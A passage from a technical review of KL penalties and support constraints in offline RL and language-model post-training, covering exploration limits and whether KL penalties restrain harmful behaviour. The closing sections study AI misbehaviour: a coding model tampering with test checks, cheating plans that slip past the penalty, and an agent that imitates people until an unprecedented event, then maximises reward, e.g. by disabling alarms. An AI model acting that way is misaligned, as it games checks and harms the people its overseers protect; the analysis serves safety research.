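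They also found that BEAR almost never satisfied its constraint at the recommended setting. BEAR raises the weight on MMD whenever the policy exceeds the limit, so the weight kept rising throughout training. BEAR therefore applied a strong MMD penalty rather than enforcing a support constraint, and its success is weak evidence for support constraints.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum add that testing KL with the settings that work best for MMD makes KL look worse than it is. This cannot fully explain the earlier result, because Kumar and colleagues had tuned their KL version too. Other parts of the algorithms may account for the disagreement. *BRAC+* (2021) shows that value estimates can diverge even when the policy update includes a penalty for leaving the data. It adds a term that restrains the value network's gradients and replaces the sampled KL estimate with a less noisy upper bound. The method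 outperformed earlier ones of its kind by 40 to 87 per cent.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum suspected that their robot data did not distinguish support constraints from distribution constraints. Noise in the behaviour policy sent the robots into many states, but the data had little variety of actions within any one state. They expected the distinction to matter more in contextual bandits, where a single choice leads directly to a reward. Answering a prompt is a contextual bandit problem if the whole response is treated as a single action.

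### One penalty weight for very different states

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, proposed that distribution constraints fail when behaviour in the data varies much more in some states than in others. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them bad. A good policy should stay close to the data at the light and depart from the average driver when merging. A distribution constraint with one weight for all states has difficulty doing both.

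A KL penalty with a single weight β can fail where a support constraint works. Suppose that in a wide room the data contain the wrong direction 80 per cent of the time and the right one 5 per cent, and that the right one is worth 0.1 more. The best policy under the penalty favours the right direction only if β is below 0.1/ln 16, or about 0.036. Now suppose that in a narrow hallway the data contain a safe action 99 per cent of the time and a crash 1 per cent, but a faulty estimate makes the crash look better by 0.5. The policy favours the safe action there only if β is above 0.5/ln 99, or about 0.11. No β meets both conditions, but a support cutoff of 0.02, which excludes any action taken less than 2 per cent of the time in a given place, permits the right direction in the room and rules out the crash in the hallway.

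Singh and colleagues built a maze in which the behaviour policy always moved towards the goal in the hallways but moved away from it 80 per cent of the time in the rooms. They tested AWR, which imitates the data but gives more weight to better actions, and CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data. Neither method reached the goal at any penalty strength tested. The agents wandered around the rooms when the penalty was strong and hit the hallway walls when it was weak. Singh and colleagues' own method, ReDS, succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

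ReDS modifies CQL by training an extra model to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated values. It then lowers those values further, so the policy can avoid common mistakes while staying within the data's support. Singh and colleagues also prove that if the policy has to diverge from the data by very different amounts in different states, no single weight on a distribution constraint can guarantee both safety and a large improvement over the behaviour policy.

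| Task | Spread of divergence across states | CQL success | ReDS success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects into bins, easy | 7.9 | 31.2% | 31.4% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 48.7 | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Sorting objects into bins, hard | 59.6 | 6.1% | 23.1% |

ReDS helped where the required divergence varied most. On four new maze datasets with more variation than the standard ones, ReDS scored 73 against CQL's 55 in the best case and 45 against 50 in the worst. BEAR scored zero on the two hardest, so a method designed to enforce a support constraint can still fail. Singh and colleagues measured much less variation in the standard maze datasets, and argue that this is why distribution constraints had done so well on the usual benchmarks.

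These comparisons are weaker evidence about KL than they might seem. CQL's penalty, averaged over the policy's actions, is the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour far more heavily than KL does. AWR's failure in the maze is better evidence, since AWR targets the same optimum as a KL-penalised objective.

### When the reference policy is overconfident

Rudner and colleagues studied a setting closer to RLHF. The agent first learned to imitate a small set of expert demonstrations. It then kept collecting new experience as it trained further, with a KL penalty for diverging from the policy it had learned by imitation.

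The reference policy was a neural network that gave a mean and a variance for each movement. Its variance shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where its predictions were least reliable. The KL divergence between two bell-shaped distributions includes the squared distance between their means divided by twice the reference variance. A policy mean ten reference standard deviations away therefore adds 50 nats. If the reference's standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, the same distance between means adds 5,000. The penalty then pulls the policy strongly towards the network's poor predictions in unfamiliar states.

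Rudner and colleagues used a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, keeping the reference's average movements the same and changing only its variance. With the usual neural-network estimates of uncertainty, the trained policy succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and then got worse. Following the reference's average movements alone succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. Setting a minimum value for the neural network's variance did not solve the problem.

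A cutoff based on the same overconfident reference would not solve the problem either, because it would exclude the good movements. The effect should be milder in language models, where even a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference adds only 13.8 nats to the penalty.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier support methods still penalise too much. One of them, SPOT, penalises the negative log probability of each action under the behaviour policy, so it favours common actions over rare ones within the support. The paper's own method, OSC, applies the same penalty to every action outside the support and none to actions inside it.

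A grid in which only one path leads to the goal illustrates the difference. The behaviour policy becomes less likely to choose the right move as it approaches the goal. A policy with BRAC's KL penalty reproduced this decline, and SPOT failed where the right move was too unlikely.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the two kinds of constraint on one scale. The best policy in their framework is proportional to

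b(a|s)^k · exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where τ is a temperature that sets how strongly values affect the choice. With k = 1 this is the optimum under a KL penalty. With k = 0 the behaviour policy's probabilities no longer matter inside its support, and with a large k the policy mostly imitates the data. Their algorithm, ACPO, adjusts k during training.

The table gives total scores on a common benchmark, where expert performance is 100 per dataset. IQL is a widely used method that avoids estimating the values of unseen actions.

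| Method | Constraint | Nine walking and running datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Copies the data | 466.7 | 91.6 |
| IQL | Learns values only from actions in the data | 692.4 | 378.6 |
| SPOT | Penalises rare actions more | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| OSC | Fixed penalty outside the support | 818.2 | 374.3 |
| ACPO | Adjusts between support, KL and imitation | 802.7 | 432.0 |

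OSC's advantage over SPOT supports the case for not penalising actions inside the support, though that advantage also depended on a better model of the behaviour policy. With the older kind of model SPOT uses, OSC did poorly in many environments, because a small error near the cutoff can switch the whole penalty on or off. Gao and colleagues also found that an intermediate cutoff worked best, as Kumar and colleagues' bound suggests.

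Han and colleagues compared ACPO, which adapts its constraint during training, with versions that kept the constraint fixed at support, KL or near-imitation. ACPO consistently performed best across six datasets. It often tightened the constraint early in training, when value estimates were poor, and relaxed it later. The right constraint therefore seems to depend on how reliable the value estimates are at the time.

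*LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) builds the support constraint into the policy. It trains a decoder to turn random noise into actions like those in the data, and the policy can choose only the noise. With this constraint alone, the policy in a simple navigation task stayed within the support but settled on an action that the value estimate wrongly rated highest, and the agents got stuck against a wall. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices, solved this. With the same settings throughout, the full method achieved or came within 5 per cent of the best average success rate in 34 of 40 test settings.

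The entropy bonus is closely related to a KL penalty. The decoder is an invertible map from uniform noise to an imitation of the behaviour policy. Invertible maps preserve KL divergence, so if the decoder is exact, rewarding entropy in the noise is the same as penalising KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Zhang and colleagues tried a different noise distribution, which breaks this equivalence, and got similar success on the one task they tested. Their results do not show that a support constraint works without any pull towards the behaviour policy's probabilities.

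### New trajectories from familiar steps

Under a support constraint on actions, a policy can still follow trajectories that appear nowhere in the data. If one driver's log contains a route from a village to a bridge and another's contains a route from the bridge to an airport, the policy can join them and drive from the village to the airport, although no driver in the data did. Singh and colleagues describe the aim as a policy that matches the best human driver in each situation and so drives better than any single driver.

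With two permitted actions at each of ten decisions, there are 1,024 possible plans, and a dataset might contain only a few dozen. Researchers call the ability to combine parts of recorded trajectories into new ones "stitching". Han and colleagues describe the maze datasets as a test of stitching because the data contain no optimal trajectories. On the four medium and large maze datasets in Gao and colleagues' comparison, plain imitation scored between 0 and 0.4, while OSC scored between 39 and 78.

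The same applies to text, where the gap between the probability of each step and that of the whole sequence can be far wider than in the ten-step plan described earlier. Suppose the base model gives each of a thousand tokens in a response a probability of 0.01. A cutoff of 0.005 per token permits them all, but the whole response has a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. A policy that always wrote this response would diverge from the base model by about 4,605 nats. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty on the whole response would be about 4.6, more than a reward of 1 could offset, so it would rule out this policy even though the token cutoff allows it.

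Few useful discoveries need a thousand unlikely tokens. If the policy always chooses ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.01 under the base model, and otherwise samples like the base model, the divergence is 46 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.46 at β = 0.01. The KL penalty therefore allows a few unusual choices in an otherwise ordinary response.

Stitching works differently for text. Two robot trajectories can pass through almost the same state, so a learner can follow one and then switch to the other. A language model's state is the entire text so far, which rarely repeats exactly. Whether the model can continue a new combination sensibly depends on how well the base model generalises to an unfamiliar beginning.

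In this example f(ε), the frequency of the rarest state that permitted steps can reach, would be at most about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which makes Kumar and colleagues' bound useless. A cutoff on tokens therefore gives no useful guarantee that a long response resembles anything in the data.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

A fixed reward model is much like an offline value estimate. It learns from a limited set of human judgements and can be badly wrong about unfamiliar responses, and training favours the responses it overrates. New samples don't correct these errors, because the same reward model scores them. Ziegler and colleagues' "These These These" strings are an example of this failure. Developers can correct the errors by having people judge new responses and retraining the reward model on those judgements.

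Offline RL's tendency to select overestimates carries over to RLHF better than its tendency to build up errors. In the usual RLHF set-up, the reward model scores a finished response, so its mistakes do not pass back through a long chain of value estimates that each depend on the next. Some algorithms, such as PPO, do learn values for partial responses, but they learn them from fresh samples with their actual scores.

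The reference policy also differs. Offline methods often have to estimate the behaviour policy from data, and poor estimates caused problems for both OSC and the KL penalties that Rudner and colleagues studied. In fine-tuning, the developer can compute the base model's probabilities exactly. But the base model's support only approximates the region where the reward model is accurate, because the human judgements used to train the reward model may concern responses from other models, or too few responses to cover what the base model can write.

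A correct checker has no such region, because it scores a proof correctly whether or not anyone has written a similar one. This removes the main reason for a constraint in offline learning. An offline learner can't tell from its data how an untried action would turn out, but in RLVR the model can write an untried solution and have the checker score it at once. Gao and colleagues' results show that such feedback helps robots too. When they let their maze agents practise for a million steps and gradually weakened the support penalty, the total score rose from 364 to 577 out of 600.

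If the offline results carry over to RLHF with a fixed reward model, training without any constraint will eventually raise the measured reward while true quality falls. A support constraint on whole responses should beat a KL penalty on prompts where the base model's answers vary widely, most are mediocre, and the reward model scores them all reliably. Where good answers are already common, the choice of constraint should make little difference, as in BRAC. If the reward model scores an answer inside the support too highly, the KL penalty should be safer, because a support constraint would let the policy give that answer every time. A cutoff on single tokens should offer little protection in long responses. Researchers have since tried support constraints in RLHF, which tests some of these predictions more directly than robot experiments can.

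For RLVR with a correct checker, weakening or removing the KL penalty should not produce false gains. A support constraint would only exclude correct solutions below its cutoff. A checker with weak tests is more like a flawed reward model, because training can reinforce incorrect solutions that pass.

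## How the base model limits search, with or without a penalty

A training run that samples eight responses per round needs 125,000 rounds on average to find its first success on the problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts. There is a 5 per cent chance that three million attempts all fail. A run that spends only 1,000 rounds on the problem has less than a 1 per cent chance of sampling a correct solution.

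Until the run samples a success, it can't learn from the rewards on this problem, and changing β does not help. The KL penalty has no effect at the start, because the policy is still identical to the base model. If training on other problems changes the policy, the penalty pulls it back towards the base model's success rate of one in a million. Setting β to zero removes that pull, but the run still has to sample a success.

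When the penalty sets the limit, even perfect training would not produce the behaviour often, because the best policy under that penalty rarely produces it. Lowering β removes this limit. Sampling can instead keep training from ever reaching the best policy. At β = 0.05 that policy already solves the problem nearly every time, so lowering β further would gain very little. Reaching it would take more samples, a better way to search, a more informative reward or a better base model.

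### Separate costs for rewards and samples

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi ask how much of this search a better algorithm could avoid. They count reward queries and sampling calls. A reward query returns the score of one response, which may require a person's judgement or a run of a proof checker. A sampling call generates one response from a model. The learner has no information about the possible responses beyond what its sampling calls return, but in the less restrictive version of the set-up it may sample from any model in the family it is training.

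Each model in that family represents a response by d numbers, called features. It multiplies the base model's probability for the response by exp(s/β), where s is a weighted sum of the features, and then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best policy under a KL penalty belongs to this family.

Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of sampling calls a learner needs. In simplified form, the bound is, up to a constant, the smaller of the best policy's coverage coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. The formula for the optimum implies that the coefficient never exceeds exp(R/β), so the bound reduces to the coefficient. The precise theorem is somewhat weaker. For a maximum reward of 1, it has exp(1/(2β)) in place of exp(1/β). It also requires many features and does not apply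 to learners that query at least an eighth as many rewards as there are possible responses. For a one-in-a-million solution at β = 0.05, the coverage coefficient is about 998,000, but the theorem guarantees only that some problem of this kind needs on the order of 22,000 calls. At β = 0.01, the guarantee rises to the order of a million. The bound rises as β falls because a weaker penalty allows the best policy to lie further from the base model.

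The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. A tuned model is very unlikely to produce this response unless its weights point in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can search for such weights by trial and error, but the number of sets it must try grows exponentially with d. Otherwise it has to sample from the base model until it draws the hidden response.

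The number of reward queries can be far smaller. Online DPO, which repeatedly samples from the current model, collects rewards and retrains, can need as many reward queries as the coverage coefficient. A variant called XPO adds a bonus to the training objective that encourages unfamiliar responses. However rare the good responses are, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best penalised reward. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 queries. This works because the features determine the reward, so once the learner has rewards for responses that differ in every relevant direction, it can predict the rewards for the rest.

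Researchers call this active exploration. It would save a lot if each reward query were a week-long laboratory test of a molecule. It saves much less in RLVR on mathematics, where generating a long solution usually takes more computation than checking its final answer.

### Searching with the base model

XPO needs few reward queries, but nobody knew how to optimise its objective efficiently. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which also needs few reward queries. The number of sampling calls it makes grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient.

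The algorithm first draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It obtains a pair's rewards only if the difference between their features is unlike any it has already collected, so the collection stays small however many pairs it draws. It then fits a reward model to the collected rewards and uses it to filter further samples from the base model, keeping each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. If the collection gives too little information about a response, the algorithm treats its predicted reward as zero, so that it does not favor responses because of prediction errors in unexplored directions. It obtains rewards for the responses it keeps, refits the reward model and repeats.

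This method still needs the base model to produce the rare response. The policy it returns also generates each answer by filtering draws, and it needs roughly as many draws as the coverage coefficient. For the one-in-a-million problem, that is about a million draws per answer.

A method that changes only the training objective can't achieve the same efficiency in both reward queries and running time. Foster and colleagues consider every algorithm that requests rewards only for responses sampled directly from models in the family, which includes any method that picks its next model by minimising a loss. They prove that no such algorithm can both use few reward queries and run in polynomial time, even if the running time can also grow polynomially with exp(1/β). The proof hides a hard logic puzzle in the features. Unless a model's weights solve much of the puzzle, the model almost always gives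 a useless response. The result depends on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that uses very many reward queries. If the checker takes little compute to run, a developer can make that many queries, and the number of samples becomes the more relevant limit.

### The same barrier without a penalty

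Foster and colleagues' objective includes a KL penalty, but *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar barrier for training without one.

They study a linear autoregressive model, which picks each token using a weighted sum of fixed features of the text so far. Training changes only the weights, similar to freezing every layer of a language model except the last. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long, and each token is chosen from k options. They also assume a margin γ, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least γ above every alternative whenever the earlier tokens are correct.

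Their algorithm raises the probability of a response if it is correct and changes nothing if it is wrong. When the current policy fails on a prompt, the algorithm draws more responses, half from the base model and half uniformly at random, until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the number of reward queries needed for a success rate of 1 − ε is, ignoring logarithmic factors,

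(1/α + 1/ε) / γ².

The term 1/α is the average number of queries needed to find one success, and 1/γ² is roughly the number of successes the model must learn from. With α at one in a million and γ = 0.1, the total is about 100 million queries. Raising the target from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 90,000 queries.

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, reach a similar result by letting the learner concentrate on prompts it still gets wrong. The computation required then grows with the coverage coefficient plus 1/ε, where ε is the error rate, instead of with the coefficient divided by ε. For a coefficient of a million and an error rate of 1 per cent, this replaces 100 million with about one million, before other factors, but the learner still has to do the initial search.

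A base model is usually much better on some prompts than on others. Suppose it gives the correct response a probability of at least 1 per cent on 95 per cent of prompts, and does no better than random guessing on the other 5 per cent. Training can reach an error rate of 6 per cent with a moderate number of queries, but reaching 4 per cent requires solving some of the prompts in that last group. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that this can take on the order of k^N queries for responses of N tokens with k options each, which is about 10¹⁹² for 128 tokens with 32 options each.

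They also prove that no algorithm using the base model and a reward for only the final response can do substantially better in the worst case. Better pretraining does not always remove this limit. If there are too few labelled examples to reach a given error rate by pretraining, for any pretraining method there are problems on which the resulting model still only guesses on a fraction of prompts equal to that error rate.

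### Rewards for each step

The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps when the learner must get every step right before receiving any reward. In the ten-step plan described earlier, the base model makes each right choice with probability 0.1, so a learner rewarded only at the end needs ten billion attempts on average. If a checker confirms each step, the learner can retry the first step until it is right, keep it and move on to the next. It then needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all.

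Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the general version for a process reward model, which indicates after every token whether the response so far is correct. The worst case falls from about k^N to about N × k, ignoring the factor of 1/γ² and logarithms. With 128 tokens and 32 options for each, N × k is 4,096. The base model only needs to give a reasonable probability to the correct next token after a correct beginning, and even uniform guessing gives that token a probability of 1/k.

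They tested this in a simulation with these values of N and k, dividing the prompts into 32 clusters. After pretraining, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² in four clusters. Reinforcement learning with final rewards left the average success rate in those four at zero, while process rewards raised it. The overall error levelled off with final rewards but kept falling with process rewards.

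The failure with final rewards is unsurprising. Training generated about four million responses, or 128,000 per cluster, so at the initial probabilities each of the four clusters had less than a one in seven million chance of even one success. It is more informative that progress on the other clusters did not lead to success on these four, even though all the clusters shared some of the model's weights.

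Step rewards remove a limit set by sampling, but the penalty can still impose one. The table assumes that the step checks guide the search without adding to the final reward of 1.

| Behaviour and feedback | β | Best policy's success rate | Average tries before first success | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand, final reward | 0.2 | 13% | 1,000 | Penalty |
| One in a million, final reward | 0.1 | 2.2% | 1 million | Both |
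| One in a million, final reward | 0.05 | 99.8% | 1 million | Sampling |
| Ten-step plan, final reward | 0.05 | 4.6% | 10 billion | Both |
| Ten-step plan, every step checked | 0.05 | 4.6% | 100 single steps | Penalty |
| Ten-step plan, every step checked | 0.03 | over 99.9% | 100 single steps | Neither |

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that works without step rewards. It uses only rewards for complete responses but can restart from any partial response. The work it requires depends on the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any single token, given the text before it. That factor can be 2 even when the coverage coefficient for a 100-token response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. However, the algorithm needs the stronger assumption that the features are good enough to express the best policy one token at a time. In effect, this means the features can be used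 to judge how promising each partial response is. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the base model by training several real language models to produce an exact film quotation. They rewarded a response only if it contained the whole quotation.

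| Model | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples that included the quotation raised its initial success rate to 42.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100 per cent. The model could therefore learn the quotation but had never sampled it before the fine-tuning.

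Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. The model initially solved it in 3.9 per cent of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this rate to 10 per cent, while partial credit for five parts of the solution raised it to 92 per cent. They attribute the difference to the base model's poor coverage. But the initial rate is about one success in 26 attempts, and Qwen2-7B learned the quotation from a similar rate, so something besides the scarcity of successes must have slowed the training. The researchers also based the partial credit on a known solution, which nobody has for an open problem.

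Another version began by training the model away from the correct answer until it never gave that answer in 128 attempts. Partial credit then taught it many of the intermediate steps, but it still never reached the answer. Rewarding each step helps only if the model sometimes samples the next step.

### How pretraining supplies coverage

How much search is needed depends on the probability that the base model gives to good responses, much of which comes from pretraining. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure this with a coverage profile. For a given N, the profile is the fraction of responses drawn from a target distribution that are at least N times as probable under the target as under the model. Unlike the coverage coefficient, which depends on the single worst-covered response, the profile can stay low even if the model covers a few responses very badly.

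Suppose the target policy always gives the one correct answer, and the model gives that answer a probability above one in a thousand on 98 per cent of prompts. The coverage profile at N = 1,000 is then 2 per cent. Drawing a few thousand responses per prompt and keeping the best will solve nearly all of those 98 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this best-of-N method to work.

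They also explain why predicting the next token tends to produce good coverage. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, so a model that makes a training example 1,000 times less probable than it should has a loss on that example that is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Training would not select a model that did this to many examples, because its total loss would be too high. The resulting bound on coverage need not grow with response length, although the KL divergence between the data and the model often does.

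In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the KL divergence grew in proportion to problem length, while coverage hardly changed. During training, coverage sometimes got worse even as the divergence kept improving. Coverage was also the better predictor of whether at least one of N samples would be correct when N was large.

This guarantee is less reassuring for rare discoveries. Suppose a method of proof appears in one in a million texts of the relevant kind, and the model trains on 100,000 such texts. The model has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the method. If it then gives the method no probability, the KL divergence is infinite, even though the model fails to cover only a millionth of the distribution. A model can therefore have an excellent coverage profile and still lack the method that a new proof needs. Chen and colleagues also assume that the pretraining data contain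 good responses to the task at a reasonable rate.

### How far the theorems apply to real models

The theorems about fixed features don't cover learning that changes the features. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so a model may come to represent a problem differently, and two problems that once looked unrelated may then share a solution. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often behaves as if the features were fixed, which seems more plausible for a short run than for a long one that changes the model greatly.

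Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's assumption of a single correct response makes search look harder than it often is. A theorem can have many correct proofs that differ in wording, notation or lemmas. If a million correct proofs each have a probability of one in a trillion, a learner needs a million attempts on average to find any one of them, but a trillion to find a particular one. The assumption also makes their process reward unrealistically strict, because it rejects any correct step phrased differently from the reference answer. Real step checkers have to judge what a step means, and they make mistakes in doing so.

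The worst-case lower bounds show that some problems with poor coverage require an extremely large amount of search, but they don't show how many real problems are like that. Finding a hidden response is like guessing a password when nothing around the response suggests where it is. But a hard mathematics problem usually resembles easier ones, so a method that works on those may work on it too.

### Raising a rare success before sampling it

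Because all of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, training on an easy problem can raise the success rate on a hard one for which the model has never earned a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, observed this when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never sampled a correct path, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it.

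Three methods designed for scarce rewards also failed. Two of them are meant to provide dense rewards by scoring intermediate steps. They continue from a step several times to estimate whether the chance of success has changed. At first every continuation failed, so all the rewards were zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models for the continuations, which produced some non-zero scores, but training still failed. The third method encourages at least one of several attempts to succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh tried different schedules for its KL penalty. Starting with a strong penalty and then weakening it made training more stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

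Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, allowed the same basic algorithm to solve the hard ones. Training a model only on the easier graphs raised its success rate on the hard ones from undetectable to about 65 per cent before it had received any reward on them.

When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in easier graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop. When the easier graphs had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer and never learned to backtrack. Neither mixture helped with the hard graphs, so the easy problems had to exercise the skill that the hard ones required.

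None of this contradicts the lower bounds. Foster and colleagues' proof uses only one prompt, so there is no easier problem to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu allow many prompts with shared weights, but their lower bound uses features and prompts chosen to make learning as hard as possible. But by their formula, if transfer from easier problems raises α from one in a million to one in a hundred, the search term falls by a factor of 10,000.

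Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, prove that a learner can build such improvements itself when a long problem divides into short ones of the same kind. In their setting, each step of a computation updates a state by the same unknown rule, as in adding a long list of numbers modulo ten. The base model only needs to be competent on short blocks of steps. If it gets a 20-step block right half the time, its chance of getting 50 blocks right in a row is about one in 10¹⁵. If a checker can verify the state at the end of each block, the learner needs about two tries per block, or about 100 in total.

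The algorithm trains models on verified blocks, combines several of them by vote to reduce errors, and applies the combined model to one block after another. If the combined model fails on at most 0.5 per cent of blocks, it fails on at most 25 per cent of the 50-block problems. Rajaraman and colleagues call this coverage expansion, because training gives the model a reasonable chance of solving problems it could almost never solve before. The theorem requires deterministic steps, a state that contains everything relevant from the past, and a checker that can verify intermediate states. Such a checker provides much of the same information as a process reward, and many open problems don't have one.

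A strong KL penalty could slow this kind of transfer. If a model learns to backtrack on easy problems and then starts to backtrack on hard ones, the penalty applies to its changed behavior on the hard problems before any reward for solving them can offset the penalty. The penalty coefficient β can therefore affect search, even though it cannot produce the first success by itself.

Harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. A coding model may never sample a way to tamper with the well-protected tests of a hard task. But if it earns rewards for tampering with poorly protected tests on easier tasks, it may start trying on the hard ones too. The initial one-in-a-million probability would then greatly understate the risk.

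## Whether a KL penalty blocks harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations

A model that has learned to predict human writing should give very little probability to strategies that no person would use. If fine-tuning keeps a policy close to that model, the policy should avoid those strategies too, even when they would earn the highest reward. This appeals to safety researchers because nobody has to list the forbidden strategies in advance. The argument is mathematically sound if closeness is measured from actual human behaviour rather than from a model of it. If people would never disable a hospital's alarms, any policy with a finite reverse KL divergence from human behaviour never does so either, whatever the reward.

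*How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, considers how much safety depends on this effect. Its example is a machine that gets a woman out of a burning building by blowing the building up. The post suggests that such failures were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are uncommon in language models, possibly because newer algorithms limit how far training can change the probabilities of actions. A model rewarded for carrying people out the front door should not switch to explosives unless similar strategies have already succeeded in training.

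Part of this argument is about sampling, since training can't reinforce a strategy the model never samples. Some of the limits in the post's history, such as PPO's clipping, restrict each update but not the total change. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) gives the hope some newer support. It reports that when many policies would solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the base model. This is reassuring if an ordinary solution exists, but less so if only an extreme strategy earns full reward.

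A reply to the post argued that the KL penalty prevents gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. Suppose that at one point in a 10,000-token response, the base model would cheat one time in a thousand. A policy that always cheats at that point, and otherwise follows the base model's distribution, has a divergence of 6.9 nats over the whole response. Gibberish that adds 5 nats per token has a divergence of 50,000 nats. The penalty does apply to plans, but it restrains a bad plan only if the base model assigns that plan a very low probability.

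### Close to an imitator but far from the people

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a base model can give bad plans far more probability than people do. They first note that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two points close to a third are fairly close to each other. A policy and a group of people can therefore both be close to the same base model in KL divergence while the policy is infinitely far from the people.

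Suppose people never disable an alarm, the base model disables it one time in a thousand, and the policy copies the base model exactly. The policy's divergence from the base model is zero, and people's is about 0.001 nats. But the policy's divergence from people is infinite, because the policy sometimes disables the alarm and people never do. Pretraining reduces only people's divergence from the model, which barely rises when the model occasionally does something people never do.

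The infinite value exaggerates the danger here, since the policy rarely disables the alarm. The greater danger is that fine-tuning amplifies the mistake. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 1 for disabling the alarm makes the best policy disable it about 96 per cent of the time.

Even in familiar situations, the penalty for harmful behaviour grows slowly with more data. Suppose an imitator has seen n decisions in which nobody disabled the alarm. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that someone disables it at the next decision. After a million decisions, a policy that always disables the alarm has a divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator at that next decision. After a trillion, the divergence is 27.6 nats, so a million times as much data only doubles the penalty.

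### When something happens for the first time

In a situation without precedent, past decisions may provide no direct evidence. Cohen and colleagues study this case with an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator gives every program that might be producing the people's actions a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the programs that best predicted the observed actions, and averages the programs' predictions by weight.

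The agent tries to maximise its reward while a KL budget limits its divergence from the imitator over its whole lifetime. Their main theorem applies when some event E happens for the first time. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that might describe the people. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a strategy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it.
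2. The second program needs extra code to specify E, the reward, the level of reward at which the search can stop, and the search itself. Call the length of this extra code L bits.
3. The second program therefore starts with at least 2⁻ᴸ times the weight of the first. Both have made the same predictions so far, because E had never happened, so the evidence has not changed this ratio.
4. The same construction works for every program. At least a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that now start to maximise reward.
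5. The imitator must give the reward-maximising strategy at least this share of its probability. A policy that follows the strategy therefore diverges from the imitator by at most L × ln 2, or about 0.69L nats. (The published theorem states a looser limit, about twice as large.)

This limit does not depend on how long the policy follows the strategy or on what people would really have done. If L were 300 bits, the divergence would be at most 208 nats, or about 0.0002 nats per action over a million actions. With β = 0.001, the total penalty would be about 0.2. Even a lifetime budget of 10 nats would let the agent follow the strategy about 5 per cent of the time. An agent in no hurry could imitate people until something unprecedented happened and still have its whole budget left.

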